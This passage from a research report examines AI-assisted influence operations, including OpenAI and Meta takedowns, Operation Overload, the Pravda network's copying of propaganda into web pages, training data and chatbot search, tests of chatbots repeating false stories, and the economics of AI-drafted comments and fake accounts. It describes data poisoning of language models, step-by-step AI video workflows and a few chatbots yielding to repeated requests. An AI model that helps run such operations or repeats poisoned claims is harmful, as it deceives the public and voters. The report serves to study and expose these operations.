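Other operators in Moldova were already using artificial portraits. Meta's *Taking Action Against Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior in Moldova* (2024) described fake accounts that ran Facebook pages posing as independent news outlets, under names such as "Moldovan Mole" and "Gagauzia on Air". The accounts steered people towards the operation's Telegram channels. Some had profile photos probably made with a generative adversarial network, an image-making technique older than today's picture generators.

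### Writing German from Russia

Operators in Russia used ChatGPT to write posts for a German audience. OpenAI's *Operation “Helgoland Bite”* (2025) describes users who generated German texts about that year's election and against the United States and NATO. OpenAI traced some of the texts to "Nachhall von Helgoland" ("Echo of Heligoland"), a Telegram channel with 1,755 subscribers that described itself as locally run, independent German news. An X account with an AI-generated profile picture also posted the operators' texts.

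The same users asked ChatGPT for public information about German opposition activists and bloggers, including ways to contact them. They also had it translate short texts from Russian into German. These read like chat messages, and some seemed to be about when to publish posts, while others mentioned payments. The operators may therefore have been using AI to deal with German-speaking helpers as well as to write for German readers. OpenAI saw the messages but did not report who received them.

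### The Burke Institute's dozen channels

The operation behind the International Burke Institute, the supposed community of experts that OpenAI exposed in August 2026, had more channels and divided the work among several people. One operator generated German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), which routinely criticised Ukraine, the European Union and the German government and called for better relations with Russia. A second made logos for a dozen channels, including Lahme Ente, that targeted Germany, the United States, France, Poland and Turkey. According to OpenAI, the operation's channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 subscribers. Some occasionally posted about the institute or shared its posts.

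The second operator also repeatedly asked ChatGPT to summarise the channels' activity in Russian. OpenAI did not establish what the summaries were for, but a Russian speaker responsible for channels in several languages could use them to check other people's work or report to an employer.

The nineteen Russian-language channels of 2023 were run differently. DFRLab found that the person who launched the one about Sweden already had a channel about the northern seas, and that a university lecturer publicly described himself as the author of the one about Norway. They wrote in Russian about places they followed, whereas the Burke operator dealt with channels meant for foreigners and apparently preferred to read about those channels in Russian.

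OpenAI tied generated text to Lahme Ente, but for the rest of the dozen it described only the logos and the requests for summaries, which don't show who wrote the posts. One of them, "American Observer", posed as an American outlet, and its profile offered "a totally unhackneyed perspective on hazzy". ChatGPT is unlikely to have written that, so it probably came from a person with poor English or from a worse translation tool.

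OpenAI checked 36 articles linked to the institute's experts, published between September 2025 and May 2026, and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere on the internet. Some were years old, and others carried the wrong author's name. A Migration Policy Institute report, for example, appeared under the name of an Australian professor of food science. Some of the site's other text seemed to have been written by a Slavic speaker and then machine-translated. One article called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light.

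The website also had an index that supposedly measured countries' sovereignty and favoured Russia. OpenAI's models did not write the country reports that accompanied it, but OpenAI can't rule out that another company's model did. OpenAI also can't tell from its evidence whether people or scripts copied the 34 articles. It can establish that the operators used ChatGPT mainly to advertise an institution they had built by other means.

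Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations* adds details from Meta, which acted against related activity on Facebook and Instagram after OpenAI shared what it knew. The operators had tried to place fabricated research papers by invented authors on genuine academic websites. They also often used AI-generated personas, profile photos and videos of people appearing to speak to the camera. At least three of the institute's listed experts were current or former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, the American think tank where Brandt works, and none of them had heard of the institute.

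A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences and in article submissions. OpenAI couldn't determine how they were connected to the operators in Russia, so the extent of the human work is unclear. The institute disputed a report in Le Monde about OpenAI's findings. According to Brandt, the institute's website still claims a partnership with UNICEF, and its statement didn't address UNICEF's denial of one. Šlerka (2026), in *International Burke Institute*, credits OpenAI and Meta with identifying the supposed think tank as part of a Russian operation.

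A Russian operation that OpenAI exposed about six weeks later relied even more on people for its published work. As Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the operators used an invented identity to control a supposed research centre in Latin America. Local employees, who apparently did not know whom they were working for, produced much of its research. The operators used ChatGPT for other tasks, such as creating fake leaked documents. The case is only indirectly relevant to Telegram because the centre was not a channel, but a channel promoting such a centre could be full of AI-written posts that link to research by real people.

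### Rybar and the accounts around it

Rybar, the military blog that the nineteen channels often forwarded, had a large audience and its own writers before ChatGPT existed. Its main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. Mikhail Zvinchuk, a former press officer at the Russian defence ministry, founded the blog with Denis Shchukin, according to The Record's *Russian propaganda network uses ChatGPT to plan influence operations in Africa*. Independent Russian media have reported that Wagner's Yevgeny Prigozhin helped finance it.

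OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes ChatGPT accounts that the company linked to Rybar and banned. OpenAI called the operation "Fish Food" because the accounts supplied content to a network whose name means "fisherman". The users wrote their prompts mostly in Russian and asked for texts mainly in Russian, English and Spanish. Some of these texts appeared under Rybar's name: a Russian post on its Telegram channel, an English post on X, and a Spanish text with a Rybar infographic on a Spanish-language website.

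The main user also generated batches of short English comments. OpenAI found exact matches for many of them on X and Telegram accounts that had no declared connection to Rybar. Six of the seven posts generated from one request appeared on six different X accounts. On Telegram, four texts from a batch appeared on four accounts. Two of these posts quoted the other two, so the accounts seemed to be reacting to one another when a single ChatGPT user had generated all four texts.

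The accounts also promoted REST Media, a news outlet that other researchers had linked to Rybar. In August 2025, the main user pasted in a REST article that accused Germany of building an influence network in Moldova and asked for comments about it. Three of the comments then appeared on three Telegram channels, each with a link to the article. A subscriber to more than one of the channels could easily have thought that their owners had each chosen to share the story independently.

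OpenAI couldn't tell how the texts got from ChatGPT to these accounts. The ChatGPT user may have run the accounts, or may have passed the texts to colleagues or paid partners. In another prompt, the user had ChatGPT translate into English a list of services that Rybar could offer to unnamed clients. The list included running X and Telegram accounts, and a "network of amplifiers". Rybar may already have had access to such accounts, though sales pitches can be exaggerated. The accounts that posted the ChatGPT texts also sometimes posted text that OpenAI's models hadn't written, so they had at least one other source, whether a person or another AI model.

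The evidence doesn't show how much of Rybar's own output came from AI. OpenAI matched individual texts but didn't report what share of the total they made up. A channel that size could use ChatGPT for a few posts, or only for translations, while its staff wrote the rest.

### Plans and sales pitches

Besides the accounts and amplifiers, Rybar's list of services included a bilingual website of "investigative journalism" about Africa and paid publications in French-language media. The same user asked ChatGPT to edit a proposal for what appeared to be an election interference team in Africa. The team's work would include recruiting local agents and organising large events, and the most ambitious project would cost up to $600,000 a year. Other prompts concerned an information campaign in the Democratic Republic of Congo, the electoral process in Burundi and Cameroon, and options for Madagascar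 that included inflaming protests.

OpenAI found no activity on the ground in Africa that matched these plans. The plans may have been offers that no client accepted, or projects that left no public trace. The prompts show the user's intentions more clearly than most evidence about influence operations does, but the user was trying to sell something.

The model seems to have contributed to planning mostly by translating and editing documents that people had already drafted. In the same publication, OpenAI describes a similarly limited role in a Chinese operation. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who later became Japan's prime minister. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without its help. OpenAI found posts from the campaign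 on sites such as X, Pixiv and YouTube, but not on Telegram. The user's reports also mentioned AI models running on the operation's own computers, whose output OpenAI could not have seen.

### Video

One Rybar user made videos to promote the brand with Sora, OpenAI's video generator. A fuller account of how operators produce video comes from OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), about a Russian operation that published on YouTube and TikTok. In its most elaborate videos, the process was:

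1. The operators had ChatGPT write a script in Russian.
2. They divided the script into pieces of two sentences and asked ChatGPT to write a video prompt for each.
3. They apparently gave those prompts to another company's model, which made the footage.
4. ChatGPT translated the whole script into French for an African audience.

Other, simpler videos alternated short clips of an AI-generated newsreader with real footage from or about Africa. ChatGPT generated the scripts, hashtags, and descriptions designed to help people find the videos. The TikTok channel with the newsreader had 56 videos, and the YouTube channel had 50.

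A caption in one video contained a French spelling mistake, "ces" for "ses", that was not in ChatGPT's translation. The two words sound alike, so OpenAI concluded that a person or program had transcribed the caption from the audio and that nobody with good French had read it afterwards. As with the Moldovan posts, the operators could produce material in a language faster than they could check it.

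OpenAI couldn't identify the services that made the newsreader or the other footage. A Telegram channel could post the same files, but Stop News is evidence about video production, not about Telegram. OpenAI quoted VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, as finding that Stop News's use of AI images had "fallen drastically" after OpenAI and Meta published reports on the operation.

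Stop News appeared to be the work of a marketing company. Its ChatGPT accounts also produced advertisements for businesses in Russia, including unlicensed online gambling. The company could use the same staff and software for propaganda and ordinary advertising.

### Channels with little human editing

A channel that rewrites other people's news and sells advertising would be easier to automate than any of these operations, because it needs no invented people or political line. *How can AI agents support journalists' work?*, a 2025 paper on newsroom tools, describes TeleFlash, a system for reporters that uses a language model to gather, filter and summarise posts on a chosen topic from many Telegram channels. Someone could connect such a system to their own channel and publish the summaries without an editor.

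*TeleTwin* (2026) describes an hour-by-hour simulation of 124 real channels that covered Gaza and Iran. Twenty of them, which belong to official bodies and state media, serve as sources of outside news, and a language model plays the other 104. For each channel, the model receives the description, the main language, eight of its posts as examples of style, how often the channel forwards posts, and up to fifteen channels it forwards from most. The model isn't told the channel's political position and has to infer it from the description and posts. The simulation is meant for testing ways to detect AI-run operations. It suggests that such a channel might need little set-up, but it isn't evidence that anyone is running one.

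The clearest commercial case is on YouTube. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a network of channels that used artificial hosts and AI-generated banners, one of them covered in meaningless text. Many of the videos summarised real events, such as negotiations over the war in Ukraine, alongside invented ones. The only sign of AI viewers saw was YouTube's standard label for automatic dubbing.

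There seems to be no comparable public case on Telegram. This may be because Telegram, unlike YouTube, does little to bring strangers to a new channel. Investigators may also have had little reason to look, since a channel that rewords sports results poses little political threat.

Selling advertising on Telegram and running several channels at once are well-established practices that don't depend on AI. Meduza's *Telegram is full of channels posting videos of Ukrainian POWs being killed* (2026) draws on an investigation by the Russian outlet iStories into channels that publish such videos and earn money mainly from advertising and donations. iStories found that one 24-year-old ran a network of four with a combined 115,000 subscribers. He said he had only handled the advertising and "didn't even know what they were about". That may be an excuse, but an owner who cares only about advertising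 has an obvious reason to let software choose the posts.

A recent case from Moldova comes closest to automated news on Telegram. Colun (2026), in *Aceeași știre, mai multe „surse”. Cum se fabrică „consensul” pe Telegram*, followed seven anonymous Russian-language channels from 26 to 28 September 2026 and examined more than thirty posts with about 300,000 views in total. Fifteen times, the same subject appeared in two or three of the channels, once only 26 seconds apart. One channel, "Молдова Live", published rewritten versions of all eleven stories that Colun tracked from another, "Moldova 24", with delays ranging from seconds to fifteen minutes.

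When Moldova 24 reported a new price for household gas, a second channel had the story 84 seconds later, and Молдова Live had it about eleven minutes after that. Colun points out that many outlets would report a gas price quickly, so speed alone doesn't prove coordination. It was more suspicious when the channels also repeated the political interpretation attached to the news without naming the source.

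Twenty-six seconds is very little time for a person to notice a post, reword it and publish it, but a language model could do it easily. However, the channels might share an editor who prepares several versions in advance, or all be rewriting the same earlier source. A longer record would help separate these explanations. If one channel reworded another's posts within a minute at all hours, and copied its typing errors and retracted stories too, software would be by far the most likely explanation. Even then, the software could belong to a political operation or someone selling advertisements.

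## How does material from Telegram reach websites, other platforms and chatbots?

Operators copy Telegram posts to websites and other social networks, and send newsrooms links to the posts. Some of the material then turns up in chatbots' answers, so it can reach people who have never used Telegram. These operators use Telegram mainly to store material and start spreading it. It suits both purposes because anyone can open a link to a post in a public channel, and outside software can copy posts through the API. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) also lists Telegram and X among the networks with less strict moderation.

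An operation's Telegram posts may be aimed at a different audience than its other material. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), which researches extremism and disinformation, left Telegram out of its study *Operation Overload's underwhelming influence and evolving tactics* because the operation's posts there often seemed meant for Russian speakers. But the same post can reach both Russian subscribers and foreign journalists. In *Operation Overload* (2024), the Finnish software company CheckFirst found that most of the links the operation emailed to newsrooms and fact-checkers led to Telegram posts.

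### Operation Overload: from a fake video to a fact-checker's inbox

Operation Overload is a pro-Russian campaign that makes fake news items and then asks journalists to check them. It has been active since 2023, and other researchers call it Matryoshka or Storm-1679.

The operators start by making the fake, often a short video with the stolen logo of a well-known news outlet. They often tie it to a real event. The day after the US House of Representatives approved military aid for Ukraine in April 2024, they posted a video with the New York Times logo claiming Hamas had warned that the weapons would end up with terrorists. Some later videos used cloned voices. *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools*, a WIRED article by Gilbert, describes one from February 2025. The operators took a video of Isabelle Bourdon, a researcher at the University of Montpellier, talking about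 a prize she had won, and replaced her words with a cloned voice that urged Germans to riot and to vote for the far-right party Alternative for Germany (AfD).

Next they post the fake on Telegram, where the campaign used more than 600 channels by 2025. In one case from the 2024 report, three channels posted the same image of fake graffiti within one second, about fifteen seconds after someone had first uploaded it. CheckFirst concluded from technical traces in the file that a single account had sent it to all three.

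On X, the operators use one account to post a fake and another to reply to news organisations and fact-checkers with a link to it. On 2 February 2024, an account posted a fake film poster about Zelensky that supposedly came from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. Within hours, a second account had written 128 replies aimed at more than 140 organisations. CheckFirst found 100 such accounts, which had targeted over 800 organisations in more than 75 countries. At least twenty were repurposed old accounts, and some showed signs of hacking. One still had the photo of a teenager from Puerto Rico and had not posted for nine years.

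The operators also email newsrooms links to the fake in several places and ask them to check whether it is real. A journalist who searches for the story will find it on Telegram, on X and sometimes on websites the operators control, which makes it look widespread. CheckFirst calls this technique "content amalgamation". The emails waste fact-checkers' time, and a published debunking still spreads the story to new readers.

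Counts of the emails vary widely. CheckFirst's summary of its 2025 report, written with the London nonprofit Reset Tech, mentions over 700 recorded emails since September 2024, while Gilbert says up to 170,000 were sent to more than 240 recipients. Multiplying 700 by 240 gives 168,000, so the larger figure is probably a maximum that assumes every recipient got every email.

### How much did AI raise Overload's output?

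CheckFirst and Reset Tech counted 230 separate items (videos, pictures, QR codes and fake websites) between July 2023 and June 2024, or about 19 a month, and 587 in the roughly eight months to May 2025, or about 70 a month. Videos rose from 150 to 367 over roughly the same periods, also between three and four times as many a month. The researchers attributed the increase to free consumer AI tools and said AI had helped to make most of the newer items.

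AI probably accounts for much of the increase, but the counts aren't enough to determine how much. The campaign also moved to new platforms in those months, and the operators may have had more money or staff. Investigators also find more of a campaign's material once they know about it. The operators often made several items for the same story, so the number of stories rose less than the number of items.

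An image expert who examined the first year's graffiti pictures for CheckFirst thought a designer had drawn the graffiti and blended it into photographs of walls, which takes skill the first time and much less after that. By 2025 the operators were using an image generator for some of their pictures, including scenes that supposedly showed Muslim migrants rioting in Berlin and Paris. Detection software gave a 99% likelihood that these came from Flux, a generator made by the German company Black Forest Labs. The company told WIRED that it builds in metadata that lets platforms recognise AI images, but the researchers found none in the pictures they reviewed. The operators' emails weren't AI-written.

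Production does not seem to have slowed in 2026. *Desinformation vor Landtagswahlen* (Smirnova and Meyer, 2026), a follow-up study for the German research centre CeMAS, documented 141 different videos about German elections between 30 June and 28 August. That is about 70 a month on one country's politics, compared with roughly 45 a month on all subjects in the 2025 count. The videos falsely accused 53 politicians from the Christian Democrats, Social Democrats, Greens, Left and Free Democrats of murder, corruption, addiction and other things. The operators spread the videos mainly on X.

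Smirnova and Meyer also cite earlier studies that linked the campaign to the Social Design Agency and Struktura, Russian companies that run influence campaigns for the presidential administration. One clue was a leaked presentation that included a Telegram channel from Overload's network. The Social Design Agency's own leaked documents mention the group that made the presentation. VIGINUM and the EU's diplomatic service describe the campaign only as pro-Russian.

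The campaign's output has grown. But according to SEE Check's *Operation Overload in SEE*, its effect on fact-checkers in Southeast Europe has "significantly diminished" as they have learned to recognise its emails and improved their digital security.

### The Pravda network: from a Telegram post to a web page

The Pravda network copies posts from Telegram channels and articles from Russian state media, translates them automatically and publishes them on websites that look like local news, so it needs hardly any writers and no fake videos. VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024 under the name Portal Kombat and traced it to Tigerweb, an IT company in Crimea.

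In March 2026 the network had more than 150 websites in over eighty languages, according to DFRLab. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper by the makers of a language model, gives VIGINUM's earlier count of over 190 sites and an output of 3.6 million articles in 2024, or almost 10,000 a day. The network "does not produce original content", according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), so press reports that describe these articles as AI-generated can be misleading. Machine translation and automatic publishing are enough to produce this many articles.

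The Pravda network's five largest sources are the news outlets TASS, RIA Novosti, Lenta, Komsomolskaya Pravda and RT. DFRLab doesn't rank the Telegram channels separately, but it describes the channels involved in one case from February 2026. On 3 February, nine channels and twenty Pravda websites reported that Zelensky had told the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, that the situation at the front was catastrophic. The channels belonged to Russian war correspondents and to Russian and local news feeds aimed at Europe. They included French and Portuguese versions of "Ukr Leaks" and @pravdarocom, whose name suggests that it belongs to the network.

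All of them cited an article by Radio Prima, a local Belgian station that mostly covers entertainment. No other Belgian or Ukrainian outlet reported the call, and DFRLab thinks it probably never happened. Some of the Pravda pages also cited the war correspondents' Telegram accounts, so readers might have thought that several people had confirmed the story, when all of them had taken it from the same short article. The pages appeared in eleven languages, mostly French and English. The claim started on a website and was then relayed through Telegram.

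Copying also lets sanctioned outlets get around the EU's blocks. Internet providers in several EU countries block RT's main address, and Google leaves it out of search results there. But each block applies only to a particular address, so readers can still open a translated RT article on a Pravda site. Telegram and TikTok channels also get around the blocks by translating articles without crediting the source. RT itself registered a substitute address in March 2022, which still opened throughout the EU in April 2026. The EU sanctioned Tigerweb and its founder, Yevgeni Shevchenko, in 2025, but their sites remained available.

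A claim is also easier to cite when it has a web page. In *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), DFRLab and CheckFirst found links to the Pravda network in Wikipedia's source lists, in the notes that X users write to correct posts, and in chatbots' answers.

### Two ways into a chatbot

A chatbot can pick up a page in two ways. Its developer may have included the page in the training data, the text from which a language model learns, or the chatbot may find the page when it searches the web to answer a user's question. The second way works as soon as a page is online and, as Miller points out in *AI Manipulation*, doesn't involve changing the model. It is also easier to stop, because the developer can block a website from the search.

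DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many AI developers use for training data. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. The site makes copying easy by giving web crawlers a full list of its pages. Many websites in Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, unintentionally prevent copying because they load their text with a script that Common Crawl doesn't run, so the archive saved empty pages.

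DFRLab concluded that "LLM training data has already been compromised", which goes further than its tests of Pravda material support. The 40,000 Pravda pages are a tiny share of Common Crawl, which adds about two billion items with each release, and developers filter the archive before they use it. DFRLab also tested whether Llama 3.1 405B, a large Meta model that anyone can download, had memorised articles. It gave the model the opening of an article to see whether it would continue word for word. The model did so almost perfectly with an RT article about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. It couldn't reproduce anything from a website of Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl had archived almost 10,000 of that site's pages. The test couldn't settle whether the model had memorised Pravda articles, because most of them are newer than its training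 data.

TildeOpen's developers removed the Pravda sites and other sites under EU sanctions from its training data. Developers can therefore filter out known networks before training, but correcting a trained model is much harder.

Many researchers believe the network's main purpose is to influence chatbots, a tactic they call "LLM grooming", since the sites seem to make little effort to attract human readers. The best evidence of intent concerns a different organisation, a Kremlin contractor called the Social Design Agency. Bloomberg obtained 73 of the agency's internal documents, dated 2023 to 2026, as InternetUA reported in *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026). They describe plans for websites resembling Wikipedia that would influence search engines and chatbots, including about 200,000 pages for Germany. The agency got at least three such sites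 online for Armenia before the hosting company blocked them. The documents don't show that Tigerweb had the same plan or that the agency's plan worked.

### What the tests found

Concern about chatbots repeating false stories from the Pravda network began in March 2025, when NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about such stories. The Decoder's *Russian fake news network floods western AI chatbots* reports the overall result, and Militarnyi's *Russia 'Infected' Chatbots with Propaganda* adds that all ten repeated at least some of the stories and seven cited Pravda articles.

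Two later tests found much less. In *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) put questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, repeating each one four times per chatbot in each city because answers vary. In *Talking points*, a report for ISD, Maristany de las Casas (2025) tested how often ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek cited Russian state sources of any kind when asked about the war in Ukraine.

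Three tests followed in the summer of 2026. The British think tank Demos tested chatbots with false claims from the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a fake human rights organisation that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded (Nilsson-Julien, 2026, *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet*). NewsGuard and the American broadcaster NPR used stories from Russia, China and Iran (NPR, 2026, *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*). Reporters Without Borders (RSF) asked chatbots for news from sanctioned Russian outlets (Euronews, 2026, *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds*). The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, also covered the RSF test.

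| Test | Chatbots or models | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 10 | 15 false stories from Pravda | 33.5% of answers repeated the story, 48.2% debunked it, 18.2% were inconclusive |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | 13 in English; 416 answers | 5% supported a false claim, 8% linked to a Pravda site |
| Maristany de las Casas, October 2025 | 4 | 15 in each of 5 languages; 300 answers | 18% cited Russian state sources; only two links were to Pravda |
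| Demos, July 2026 | 5 | 50 false claims in 3 languages; 3,000 answers | 16.6% treated the claims as credible, 30.9% didn't mention that the source was under sanctions, 52% rejected the claims |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 6 | 30 in English on 15 false stories | About three-quarters of answers debunked the story |
| RSF, June and August 2026 | 6 | Requests for news from sanctioned outlets | 3 supplied it, 2 gave in after repeated requests, 1 refused |

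### Why the results differ

The tests measured different things. NewsGuard's 33.5% is the share of answers that repeated a falsehood, while ISD's 18% is the share that cited a Russian state source, even if the chatbot went on to contradict it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, an American think tank, reported in March 2026 that "state-aligned propaganda appeared in 57 percent of responses", a figure quoted in AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). The study counted citations of state-aligned media in answers about world conflicts, so a chatbot that accurately quoted a government's position could add to the total. RSF tested whether chatbots would comply with users who knowingly asked for a particular outlet.

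Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of mixing up falsehoods that chatbots repeated with falsehoods that chatbots flagged. NewsGuard did report debunked stories as a separate category, which weakens the charge. But it didn't publish its full set of questions or its rules for sorting the answers, so outsiders can't check how it sorted them.

The results depend heavily on the questions asked. ISD wrote three versions of each question. The share of answers that cited Russian state sources was 11% for the neutral version, 18% for the biased version and 24% for the version that demanded evidence for a pro-Russian view. NewsGuard's best-known question, "Why did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", had a false premise, because Truth Social, Donald Trump's social network, had never launched in Ukraine. Six of the ten chatbots accepted the premise, according to eNCA's *Russian disinformation 'infects'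 AI chatbots, researchers warn*.

Chatbots also give worse answers about obscure subjects. Alyukov and colleagues asked five of NewsGuard's questions, three questions about widely debunked claims, and five about details that appeared only in Pravda stories, such as particular laboratories in Ukraine and Armenia. They collected 32 answers to each question. Links to Pravda appeared in 14 of the 160 answers to NewsGuard's questions, 20 of the 160 about obscure details, and none of the 96 about widely debunked claims. Almost all the links came from Microsoft's Copilot, and only four of the 34 answers with links used them to support a false claim.

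The researchers explain this by data voids, subjects on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. A chatbot that searches the web for such a subject finds mainly what the people who invented the story have published. Like the question about Truth Social, one question in NPR and NewsGuard's test had a false premise. It asked why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled, and every chatbot corrected it. Damage to a World Heritage Site gets plenty of news coverage, whereas few reporters write about an app that has not been banned. The comparison is rough, since the two tests were more than a year apart and AFP had already debunked the Truth Social story.

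Data voids explain the pattern better than a general takeover of chatbots, but they don't rule out deliberate manipulation by the Pravda network. Alyukov and colleagues reasoned that successful grooming would make Pravda links appear on all sorts of subjects. That would be a fair test of whether the network had changed what models learn in training. But an operator relying on chatbots' live search would expect to succeed exactly on the subjects nobody else had written about. A network that publishes thousands of articles a day will fill many of these gaps whether or not it aims for them. The researchers also note that someone can create a data void on purpose.

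The Demos test is an extreme case of a void, because some of its claims, such as Ukraine putting dead soldiers into meat products, were so lurid that hardly anyone but their inventor would have written about them. *Haversack of RAG*, a post on the flyingpenguin blog, argues that the test shows only that chatbots play along with leading questions about made-up stories roughly one time in six, not that Russia had rigged its websites for AI. The post is right that the test doesn't show intent, but one time in six is still a lot for claims like these.

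The tests also used different versions of the models. OpenAI objected that Demos had tested GPT-4.1 Mini, a retired model that was available only to developers and was never the public ChatGPT. Mistral, the French AI company, made a similar point about its own model. Alyukov and colleagues and the NPR team used the chatbots as the public sees them. Even then, repeating a question could change the result. Gemini's answers to the same question differed on whether they supported the false claim in 17% of comparisons, compared with 3 to 4% for the other three chatbots.

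Language made little difference in ISD's test. Russian sources appeared in 12 of 60 answers each in Spanish and Italian, and in 9 of 60 each in French and German. These are widely used languages with large news industries, so the result may not hold for Romanian or Armenian, which have fewer reliable sources.

Public chatbots seem to have improved. They failed to debunk just over half of the false stories in NewsGuard's March 2025 test and about a quarter in July 2026, although the second test used fewer chatbots and included stories from China and Iran. Ordinary search results left falsehoods unchallenged more often than the chatbots did. The AI summaries at the top of search pages did worse than both, and Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories they covered.

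Chatbots that try to avoid state media can still cite copies of its articles on other websites. In ISD's test, ChatGPT cited an RT article about alleged Ukrainian war crimes in answer to questions in Italian, Spanish and German. It had found the article on an Azerbaijani website and cited it alongside verified sources.

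## What does AI save an operator, and which costs remain?

An influence operation has to pay for text, accounts to publish it, an audience, and people to plan the work. Generative AI has made text very cheap but has lowered the other costs much less. Operators don't publish their budgets, so the evidence comes from job adverts, market prices, leaked files and proposals that some operators have asked ChatGPT to edit.

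### The price of a comment

In *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023), Micah Musser, then at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, calculated how much a language model could save someone who needs large numbers of short posts. The paper compares a campaign in which people write everything with one in which a model drafts the posts and a person checks them.

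If people write everything, each post costs w/L, which is a writer's hourly wage divided by the number of posts the writer finishes in an hour. If a model drafts the posts, the calculation goes like this:

1. A person can prompt the model and check drafts α times as fast as they could write posts, so checking one draft costs w/(αL).
2. Generating the draft costs c.
3. Only a share p of the drafts is good enough to publish, sometimes after light editing, so the operator pays for an average of 1/p drafts per published post.

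The cost of one published post is therefore:

(w/(αL) + c) / p

| Symbol | Meaning | Musser's range | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | Writer's hourly wage | $1.41 to $9.53 | |
| L | Posts written per hour | 5 to 25 | |
| w/L | Cost of a handwritten post | $0.06 to $1.91, average $0.44 | $0.44 |
| α | How many times faster checking is than writing | 2 to 10 | 5 |
| c | Cost of generating one draft | $0.0006 to $0.024 | $0.01 |
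| p | Share of drafts that are usable | 0 to 1 | 0.5 |

In the worked example, writing a post by hand costs $0.44. Checking an AI draft costs a fifth of that, about 9 cents, and generating it adds 1 cent. Half the drafts are discarded, so each published post costs about $0.20, or 55% less than a handwritten one. The reviewer's time accounts for nine-tenths of that $0.20.

The model saves money when a published post costs less than w/L, the labor cost of a post written by a person. Because c is tiny compared with wages, this happens roughly when α, the reviewer's speed relative to a writer's, is greater than 1/p, where p is the share of drafts that are usable. A reviewer who works five times as fast as a writer therefore needs a little over one usable draft in five. Musser ran the calculation 10,000 times with values drawn at random from his ranges. On average, the model paid off once 25%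 of its drafts were usable, though the threshold could plausibly be between 12% and 51%. If 75% were usable, the expected saving over 10 million posts was about $3 million, with a plausible range of $430,000 to $9.4 million.

The ranges are wide because there is little data. Musser took his wage and output figures from a few press reports on Russian operations, including job adverts from 2014 and 2015 for the Internet Research Agency, Yevgeny Prigozhin's "troll factory". His values for α come from studies of programmers accepting or rejecting code suggested by AI, which may be a poor guide to how fast someone can check propaganda.

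His average of $0.44 is probably too high for comments. In 2022 Cyber Front Z, a Russian group, offered a reporter a job writing 200 comments per shift, at a rate that works out to about 7 to 11 cents per comment. If a human-written comment costs 10 cents, a reviewed AI comment costs 6 cents with the same α, p and c, so the operator saves 4 cents per comment instead of 24.

Musser's prices for generation date from 2023, when OpenAI charged $60 for a million tokens (words or parts of words) of GPT-4's output and its competitor Cohere charged $15. At those rates, a 40-token comment cost between 0.06 and 0.24 cents. Musser set the top of his range at ten times the GPT-4 figure to allow for operators who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

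Models as capable as GPT-4 was in 2023 have become much cheaper since then. Gilbert reported that by 2025 Operation Overload was making its fake images and videos with free consumer tools. But cheaper generation hardly affects the cost of a reviewed post. Even if generation were free, the post in the worked example would cost about 18 cents, because a person would still have to read two drafts.

Posting comments without human review saves far more, cutting the cost of each from about 20 cents to a fraction of a cent. In 2023, Musser thought most operators wouldn't risk this except in campaigns meant only to distract people. The network that blamed Moldova's president for the rain seems to have posted without review.

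The calculation also leaves out quality. Tired writers copy and paste, and their mistakes in a foreign language can expose an operation. A language model writes fluently and words each comment differently, so an operator might switch to AI even if it saved nothing.

### The price of an account

Vendors with thousands of SIM cards openly sell the verification codes needed to open comment accounts. University of Cambridge researchers publish the daily prices in the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, introduced in *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Science, 2025). The index covers more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The researchers found seventeen vendors, kept the ten with the most web traffic, and use prices from four of those at any one time.

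The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, published in December 2025, gives average prices for account verification codes in the year to July 2025. A code for Telegram cost $0.89 and one for WhatsApp $1.02. Codes for the cheapest large platforms, including Meta, cost about $0.08, and those for X and Instagram cost $0.10. Verifying a fake account on Telegram therefore cost about eleven times as much as on the cheapest platforms.

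The researchers attribute the difference to phone numbers. Telegram and WhatsApp accounts are tied to numbers that other users can see, and the country code shows where a number comes from. Someone posing as a Moldovan on Telegram therefore needs a Moldovan number and can't just buy the cheapest one. On Facebook, as the researcher Jon Roozenbeek put it, an account registered in Russia can post about American elections and "most users will be none the wiser".

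Prices before elections support this explanation. The team looked at code prices for eight platforms in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections. In the country holding the election, prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram codes and 15% for WhatsApp codes. The team found no link between prices and elections for Facebook or Instagram. Demand from operators who needed local numbers would explain this pattern, but the team inferred that demand from prices and did not see who was buying.

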